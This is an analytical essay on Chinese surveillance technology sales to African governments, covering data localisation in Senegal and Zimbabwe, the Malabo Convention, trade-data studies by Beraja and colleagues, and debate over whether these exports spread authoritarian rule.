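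Gwagwa and Townsend reply that the centre really strengthened China's economic interests. It surely did, but both claims can be true. Senegal gained physical and legal control of its servers, and China gained a contract, a borrower and perhaps later orders. The example contains no sign that China read the data or that Senegal's government used the centre against its citizens, although Gwagwa and Townsend present it as a case of sovereignty talk creating "domestic capacities for domination". Bagwandeen explains why the dependence is hard to avoid. Data centres need money, skills and reliable electricity, so a government that wants its data at home often has to hire a foreign company to build the centre.

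### A constructed example: one face, two places

To illustrate what localisation changes, suppose a trader in Harare has a face record consisting of her photograph, a numerical template, her name and her identity number. In this hypothetical case, the record is first stored on CloudWalk's servers in Guangzhou, although nobody has shown that any such record ever went there. The government then moves it to the National Data Centre in Harare. President Mnangagwa opened the centre in February 2021, and according to Travers, Zimbabwe completed it in partnership with the Chinese government.

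While CloudWalk holds the record in Guangzhou, its engineers can search it or train software on it, and so could the Chinese authorities if they obtained it from the company. Zimbabwe's police can search it only if the contract lets them or if they kept a copy. The trader can do almost nothing about this. Zimbabwean law now restricts transfers abroad, but a human rights lawyer told Travers that the authorities were "highly unlikely" to enforce it against China, and an order from a Harare court would have little effect in Guangzhou.

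After the move, the Zimbabwean state holds the record. Travers reports that officials were linking the centre to state institutions' databases, including surveillance data, so more Zimbabwean agencies than before may be able to search for the trader, though it is not public which ones. Chinese engineers might also have access to the record if they maintain the equipment, and no published contract rules that out.

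POTRAZ, Zimbabwe's telecoms regulator and data protection authority, is supposed to stop misuse. In The Zimbabwean's *The Cyber and Data Protection Act* (2026), the legal group Veritas explains that the Act forbids anyone to direct POTRAZ in its data protection role. But the President appoints its board, which must follow general policy directives from a minister. Veritas argues that the police and the defence forces don't need a data licence, because the Act does not expressly bind the state. POTRAZ takes the opposite view in its guidelines.

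Veritas does not accuse the regulator, POTRAZ, of behaving badly. POTRAZ announced mandatory inspections of organisations that control personal data from 1 September 2026, giving priority to large and sensitive collections, according to Telecompaper's *Potraz begins mandatory data protection inspections across Zimbabwe*. But the President appoints the board that the trader would rely on to restrain the President's police.

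Localisation therefore brings the record within reach of Zimbabwe's courts, where a judge could order its deletion, and makes it harder for CloudWalk to use the record again if the company has kept no copy. It cannot undo training, because deleting an image does not remove its effect on software already trained on it. If the trader joins an opposition protest, localisation may leave her worse off, because the police in Harare have more reason to look for her than an engineer in Guangzhou does, and they can arrest her.

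### Does Africa lease out its sovereignty?

Jili (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, reaches a related conclusion through a different argument. The essay's subtitle refers to the "leasing" of African sovereignty, by which Jili means that a state that hands functions such as policing to technology companies becomes partly a holding company that franchises out its operations. Leaders buy surveillance systems to strengthen the state's authority, but in doing so give some of it away. Jili counts sixteen African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations, and focuses on Nairobi. Jili writes that when such systems fail to reduce crime, officials rarely conclude that the technology was inadequate and instead commit to more of it.

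Jili, like Gwagwa and Townsend, thinks that a government can gain power over its citizens while losing independence. They differ on the cause. Gwagwa and Townsend emphasise rival great powers and self-interested African leaders, whereas Jili emphasises outsourcing itself and warns against treating China as more exceptional than it is. If Jili is right, a European or American contractor in the same position would weaken the state in much the same way. The University of Oxford's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* similarly argues that policies such as localisation, which are meant to increase autonomy, depend on capital, expertise and infrastructure that outsiders control.

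Jili's essay describes a research project, and much of it is hypothesis. Every government buys equipment from someone, so the leasing metaphor needs a test. A reasonable test is whether the buyer could change suppliers or run the system without them. Harare's current cameras seem to come from companies other than CloudWalk, which suggests that Zimbabwe was not tied to its first supplier, although the main replacements are also Chinese.

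### Balancing China with Europe and America

Gwagwa and Townsend make four recommendations. African countries should adapt their constitutional values to digital life and write AI policies that suit local conditions instead of copying foreign ones. They should bring companies and civil society into decisions that China and Russia would leave to states. They should also work through the African Union to strengthen their existing cooperation with the European Union on cyber governance and with the United States on including African languages in digital technology, partly to reduce the influence of China and Russia.

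This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, which names American corporate power as a source of domination. Gwagwa and Townsend also say that the EU wants to shape AI rules worldwide, and that people in rich, mostly Western countries write most statements of AI ethics. Africans have no vote on EU law, so adopting it as is would fail the relational test. The American part of the advice also depends on African speech and text to teach software African languages, much as CloudWalk's software needed African faces. Gwagwa and Townsend do not say on what terms Africans should provide the speech and text.

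Gwagwa and Townsend answer that African states should diversify and strengthen their partnerships, and should bargain together. They also consider the EU's data protection rules ethically justified regardless of who wrote them. This reply is fair but incomplete. A country with several possible partners can refuse a bad offer, and European law has given some Africans a remedy, as the French case against IDEMIA showed. But diversification does not help citizens whose own government is the problem, and joint bargaining requires a unity that Gwagwa and Townsend themselves say African states lack.

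In his doctoral dissertation, *Re-imagining African Unity in a Digitally Interdependent World* (2024), Gwagwa argues that foreign algorithms and data systems hold arbitrary power over Africans' choices, and that unity could help Africans resist it. He adds that some leaders misuse the idea of unity to keep power and suppress rights, at times by aligning with China and Russia. So unity, like sovereignty, must be conditional on non-domination. He appears to have published nothing further on these questions in 2025 or 2026.

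### The Malabo Convention

The African Union's Malabo Convention is a test of that unity, and countries have been slow to ratify it. Only three had done so when Gwagwa and Garbe wrote in December 2018. In May 2023 Gwagwa and Townsend wrote that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had become the fourteenth, one short of the fifteen required. The African Union's official list (2024) shows no ratification by that country. It lists Côte d'Ivoire as the fourteenth and Mauritania as the fifteenth, on 9 May 2023, the day before their essay appeared.

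The treaty came into force on 8 June 2023, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024). São Tomé and Príncipe then became the sixteenth country to ratify it, and the total was still 16 of 55 in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). Gwagwa and Townsend blame a lack of political will. Chatham House points to the treaty's design, which combines electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity, although African countries have generally passed separate laws on data protection and cybersecurity.

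MISA's *Legislative and Regulatory Reform in Zimbabwe’s Digital Sector* (2026) lists Zimbabwe among 39 countries that had not ratified the convention by July 2026. MISA also calls Zimbabwe a signatory, but the African Union's list of July 2024 shows no signature, so either Zimbabwe signed later or MISA is mistaken. Ratification might not change much. Angola ratified in 2020, but Gwagwa and Townsend still group it with Zimbabwe. Mozambique ratified in 2019, but in 2023 they listed it among the countries with no data protection law.

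## Whether selling surveillance technology spreads authoritarian rule

"Exporting repression" can mean at least three things:

1. China sells surveillance technology to undemocratic governments.
2. The technology makes those governments more repressive than they would otherwise be.
3. China passes on its own model of rule along with the equipment.

Contracts and press releases are enough to prove a sale, but to show that the technology increased repression, a researcher needs some idea of what the government would have done without it. If China were passing on a model of rule, the evidence would be laws, institutions or training that another country took from China. A country could take these without buying any surveillance technology.

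Gwagwa and Garbe conclude only that the exports call for caution and safeguards. That conclusion requires only that the sales are happening and pose a realistic risk of more repression. Their article does not argue that China is spreading its form of government. Townsend and Gwagwa add that claim in their 2023 note, writing that China exports its technology "along with a very particular ideological worldview". They cite a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and research on how China and Russia promote internet control in international organisations. But a government can buy Chinese cameras without adopting China's views on the internet, so the claim needs evidence connecting the two.

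### The supply-side case

Supply-side explanations attribute the spread of surveillance technology to the seller's aims and financing, and the financing is their best evidence. Typically a Chinese state bank lends to an African government, which uses the loan to pay a Chinese company. *Enter the dragon* (Gariba, 2023) cites Hart and Link's estimate that governments and state-owned companies in 24 African countries received 57 such loans, worth $4.7 billion, for Huawei's telecoms projects. These loans paid for telecoms infrastructure in general, so the total doesn't measure spending on surveillance. Huawei's competitors struggle to match the loan terms. Huawei also has its own financing programme for smart cities, according to CSIS's *China's Smart Cities in Africa*.

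The Chinese state also helps its companies at home. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that police contracts in China give firms access to government data, such as street camera video, that they can use to train their software. In earlier work, they found that firms with these contracts became more likely to export. China's surveillance of its own citizens thus helped to develop the software for any African government that buys it.

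The most serious allegation that a company did more than supply equipment concerns Uganda and Zambia. According to a 2019 Wall Street Journal report, Huawei employees worked with the two countries' security services to monitor opposition figures and bloggers. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* notes that Huawei denied wrongdoing and both governments disputed the account.

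Evidence that China passes on its authoritarian model comes mostly from what African officials have said. Gariba quotes a Tanzanian deputy minister at an event that China's internet regulator co-sponsored: "Our Chinese friends have managed to block such media in their country". The minister added that Tanzania was "not there yet". Nigeria's government reportedly consulted the same regulator about a national firewall around the time it banned Twitter. Both episodes show officials admiring Chinese censorship, but they don't involve surveillance cameras or show that China persuaded a reluctant government.

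The supply-side argument can hold even if Beijing has no master plan. Cheap credit, tested products, training and a respectable-sounding principle ("internet sovereignty", which China set out in a 2010 white paper) could together lead a government with only a mild interest in watching its citizens to acquire far more surveillance technology than it would have funded on its own.

### The demand-side case

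Demand-side explanations start with what the buying government wants. Jili offers one in *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), written for DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The paper draws on eleven months of fieldwork in Nairobi and examples from South Africa and Uganda. About 22 African states had contracts with companies like Huawei for digital surveillance technology. Jili says officials themselves often approached the Chinese firms, hoping to fight crime and fill gaps in their digital infrastructure.

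Kenya's government awarded a Chinese company, Nanjing Les, a contract for surveillance cameras in Nairobi in 2012. That was a year before China announced the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of infrastructure finance abroad, and two years before Huawei began selling smart city products in Kenya. The demand therefore came before the programme that critics often blame for it. But Jili calls soft loans from China's Export-Import Bank "crucial" to making such systems affordable for African governments. China has lowered the price of surveillance, which partly determines how much of it a government wants.

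A more combative version is the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Don't blame China for the rise of digital authoritarianism in Africa* (2021), which the London School of Economics published first. It argues that American critics overlook the choices of African leaders and the other countries that sell the technology. France, Germany, Israel, Britain and the United States have supplied spyware, censorship tools or similar technology to illiberal governments and fragile democracies. However, these sales don't show what effect Chinese surveillance technology has. The article also concedes that many governments prefer China as a supplier because of its long experience of censorship and surveillance, a point close to what the supply side claims. Its most useful suggestion is to look for a causal link country by country.

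Gariba calls the idea that China is exporting digital authoritarianism to Africa "misleading". The main evidence is that African governments buy from whoever will sell to them. Ethiopia, for example, used tools and services from companies in China, Germany, Britain and Italy to monitor opponents and restrict criticism. But Gariba also concludes that Chinese investment and China's example have "indirectly contributed" to the decline of democracy in Africa. Many supply-side writers could agree that China has had this influence without deliberately trying to spread authoritarianism.

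The paper's interviews give little support to either conclusion. Gariba names two interviewees, whose views differ. Eric Olander, an editor who specialises in China's relations with developing countries, said governments could misuse Western infrastructure in the same way. Francis Xavier Sosu, a Ghanaian member of parliament, thought that a government able to shut down the internet against a mass movement was conniving with the Chinese developers. Gariba also cites Gwagwa and Garbe for a framework that includes China's promotion of internet sovereignty, a subject their article does not discuss.

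### What the trade data show

Beraja and colleagues have assembled the broadest data on the trade. They began with the 1,300 sources behind a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which yielded 313 confirmed deals. They then searched the websites and press coverage of the firms in that report and of 2,878 surveillance companies from a financial database. Software identified possible deals, and research assistants checked them. The final dataset covers 1,636 deals in facial recognition and related surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

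The data cover what companies and the press made public, so secret contracts are missing. They also include sales to private firms, on the reasoning that many of these are subcontracts for governments. Prices are available for only about 5 percent of deals.

The main analysis by Beraja and colleagues covers the 100 largest economies, 52 of which they class as autocracies or weak democracies using a standard index of political regimes. Countries in that group made an average of 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, and mature democracies averaged 1.6 and 2.4. They describe China's deals as split almost equally between the two groups, while American deals go mostly to mature democracies.

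These numbers might reflect only that China trades more with undemocratic countries in general. To check, Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, controlling for the size of each economy and its distance from the exporter. Relative to those other technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to export surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. They found no such pattern in American exports. Company bans probably do not explain this difference between the two countries, since only three of the 23 American firms had announced one and the difference predated the first ban in 2018.

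Townsend and Gwagwa used an earlier version of this research and overstate its findings. They write that China had 201 facial recognition export deals "in 2022" and that a "staggering" 45 percent went to authoritarian states and weak democracies. The 201 deals must cover many years, because the newest version counts only 250 over fourteen years. The 45 percent share is not staggering either, because such regimes make up about half of the countries in the sample. The contrast with the United States does stand out.

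Beraja and colleagues also studied when governments buy, measuring political unrest from a database of news reports and comparing each country with itself over time. In a year with one standard deviation more unrest, an autocracy or weak democracy was roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, though the estimates are fairly imprecise. Imports did not rise before the unrest, and neither mature democracies nor imports from the United States showed a similar pattern. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose during unrest, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not.

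The timing supports the demand-side explanation, since it suggests that frightened governments seek out the technology. Countries that received more Chinese aid were also no more likely to import it, which supports the same explanation. But general aid is a poor measure of loans for particular camera systems, and Beraja and colleagues say they cannot test with their data whether China quietly subsidises these exports.

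### Who influenced whom?

Beraja and colleagues assess what happened after the imports by the quality of elections: whether the opposition could run without harassment, whether the media were biased, whether voting was peaceful and whether monitors were present. They do not measure arrests or violence against dissidents. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, elections got worse between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Only one of the 21 heavier importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 lighter ones. That gap rests on very few countries, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small.

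A correlation between buying Chinese surveillance technology and democratic decline could have several explanations. Suppose a president faces mass protests and, in the same year, jails the organisers, closes a newspaper and orders 2,000 cameras from China. The next election is less fair than the last. The data would show the cameras arriving just before democracy declined, even if nobody ever switched them on. The data would look the same if the cameras had helped the police find the organisers, or if a Chinese salesman had persuaded a hesitant president that mass surveillance was affordable.

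Beraja and colleagues accept this, writing that imports and the erosion of institutions "may be joint outcomes" of a government's move towards greater control. Their comparison with American technology also calls for caution. When autocracies and weak democracies imported American surveillance AI during unrest, their elections declined by a similar amount, though the estimate is less precise. If the damage came from something specific to Chinese technology, the American figures would probably look different. Even so, the paper's title and some of its conclusions suggest that China is spreading its system, which goes further than the results support.

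*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a study hosted by Stanford University, makes a more directly causal claim about Huawei's technology transfers to Africa. The continent has received nearly half of the company's transfers worldwide, and 81 percent of the African transfers went to autocracies. The study uses several methods to try to separate the effect of the technology from whatever led governments to acquire it. It finds that the transfers made digital surveillance, internet shutdowns and targeted repression easier in autocracies. They may have slightly reduced human rights abuses in democracies, although that estimate is less consistent.

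This is the best quantitative evidence here that the technology itself makes a difference. Its reliability depends on whether the methods account for governments that were already planning a crackdown when they turned to Huawei. The result also covers Huawei's digital technology broadly, and a government shuts down the internet through its control of networks, which facial recognition would not give it. The finding therefore supports worries about CloudWalk only indirectly. It is also evidence against the idea that China passes on its model, because the same company's products seem to have had different effects under different institutions.

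### When people believe they are being watched

Surveillance technology may matter even if it does not work, though both sides of the argument tend to assume otherwise. People may avoid lawful speech or activity because they fear that someone is watching. Townsend and Gwagwa cite a study of these "chilling effects" in Zimbabwe, "I started seeing shadows everywhere" by Amy Stevens and colleagues (2023). They say it demonstrates that surveillance there affects rights people need to develop their identities and take part in democracy.

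A chilling effect depends on what people believe surveillance can do. An activist who thinks a camera can recognise her may stay away from a protest even if the camera only reads number plates or is broken. In Zimbabwe, nobody has shown that CloudWalk's terminals ever worked. The lack of a documented misidentification or arrest does not prove that the agreement did no harm, because people who stayed away out of fear would not appear in court records.

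It is hard to attribute such an effect to one supplier, because Zimbabweans also have reason to fear informers, phone interception and visits from party agents, and people who censor themselves rarely know which of these threats made them do it. If believing they are watched is enough to silence people, critics' reports that overstate what the cameras can do may add to the fear.

### Eleven countries in 2026

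The most detailed recent survey is *Smart city surveillance in Africa*, published on 12 March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research institute. Researchers with knowledge of each country wrote separate reports on Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. They focused on systems that monitor public spaces using facial or number-plate recognition.

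The eleven governments have spent at least $2 billion on such systems, according to IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). African Arguments gives totals of more than $470 million for Nigeria, $456 million for Mauritius and $219 million for Kenya. Mauritius has about 1.3 million people, so it spent roughly $350 per person, against about $2 in Nigeria. Heavy spending on Chinese surveillance is evidently not confined to autocracies, since Mauritius was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa that the Economist Intelligence Unit's index ranked as a full democracy, according to Gariba.

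The South China Morning Post reported that Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries, but the institute set out to map Chinese systems, which limits what the finding shows. *Mapping the Supply of Surveillance Technologies to Africa* (Roberts et al., 2023), an earlier study from the same institute, divided the market into five categories: internet interception, mobile interception, social media surveillance, biometric identification and cameras in public spaces. A survey of cameras alone will therefore miss much of what other countries sell.

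The 2026 report's findings on finance support the supply-side explanation. ADF, a magazine from a US military publisher, quotes the report's statement that the loans "are conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services". Tied loans are common in export finance, but they prevent a government from taking the money and choosing a different supplier.

The researchers concluded that smart city surveillance was growing "without adequate legal regulation or oversight", and that none of the eleven countries gave citizens an adequate remedy for errors or abuse.

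The researchers found little independent evidence that the cameras reduce crime. Tony Roberts, one of the report's editors, told the magazine Jeune Afrique that they had not seen any government try to measure whether the systems worked. The cameras may still work, but governments have justified spending hundreds of millions of dollars on them by promising safer streets, so it is reasonable to expect them to check.

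According to the South China Morning Post, the researchers say governments "frequently repurposed" the systems to monitor opponents and activists. ADF makes the stronger claim that governments deployed them primarily for this purpose. A government that buys cameras to watch its opponents already wanted to repress them, but if it buys them for traffic and later uses them against protesters, the sale itself contributed to the repression by giving the government an option it might not otherwise have had. Researchers would need procurement records and internal orders from before and after each purchase to tell these cases apart.

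Kenya shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of Chinese cameras on repression. According to African Arguments, Amnesty International linked the crackdown on the protests of 2024 and 2025 to more than 3,000 arrests, at least 128 deaths and over 83 enforced disappearances. Amnesty found that the authorities and allied groups used surveillance, online intimidation and disinformation. African Arguments does not say how many of the victims, if any, the police found through Chinese cameras.

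### Where the two sides still disagree

The two sides agree more than a reader would expect from their titles. Jili and Gariba both accept that Chinese finance makes surveillance technology easier to buy. Beraja and colleagues find, as does the Huawei study, that the consequences depend on a country's existing political institutions. Few people in this debate now argue that China turns healthy democracies into police states by selling them surveillance technology.

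They still disagree about whether the same governments would have built comparable systems without Chinese loans and equipment. The governments probably would have acquired spyware and phone interception tools anyway, since several other countries sell them. A national camera network costs far more, and it is not obvious who else would have lent the money. The best evidence would come from governments whose Chinese loans or contracts fell through, because researchers could see whether they found another supplier, waited or gave up.

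Zimbabwe may be one such case. Its agreement with CloudWalk may have stalled, but the government still got a working camera network, with the first money due to come from a state investment fund. That fits the demand-side view. But the network took about seven years, and Huawei and Hikvision are still the main suppliers of the country's public surveillance, so the case does not show what Zimbabwe would have done without Chinese technology.
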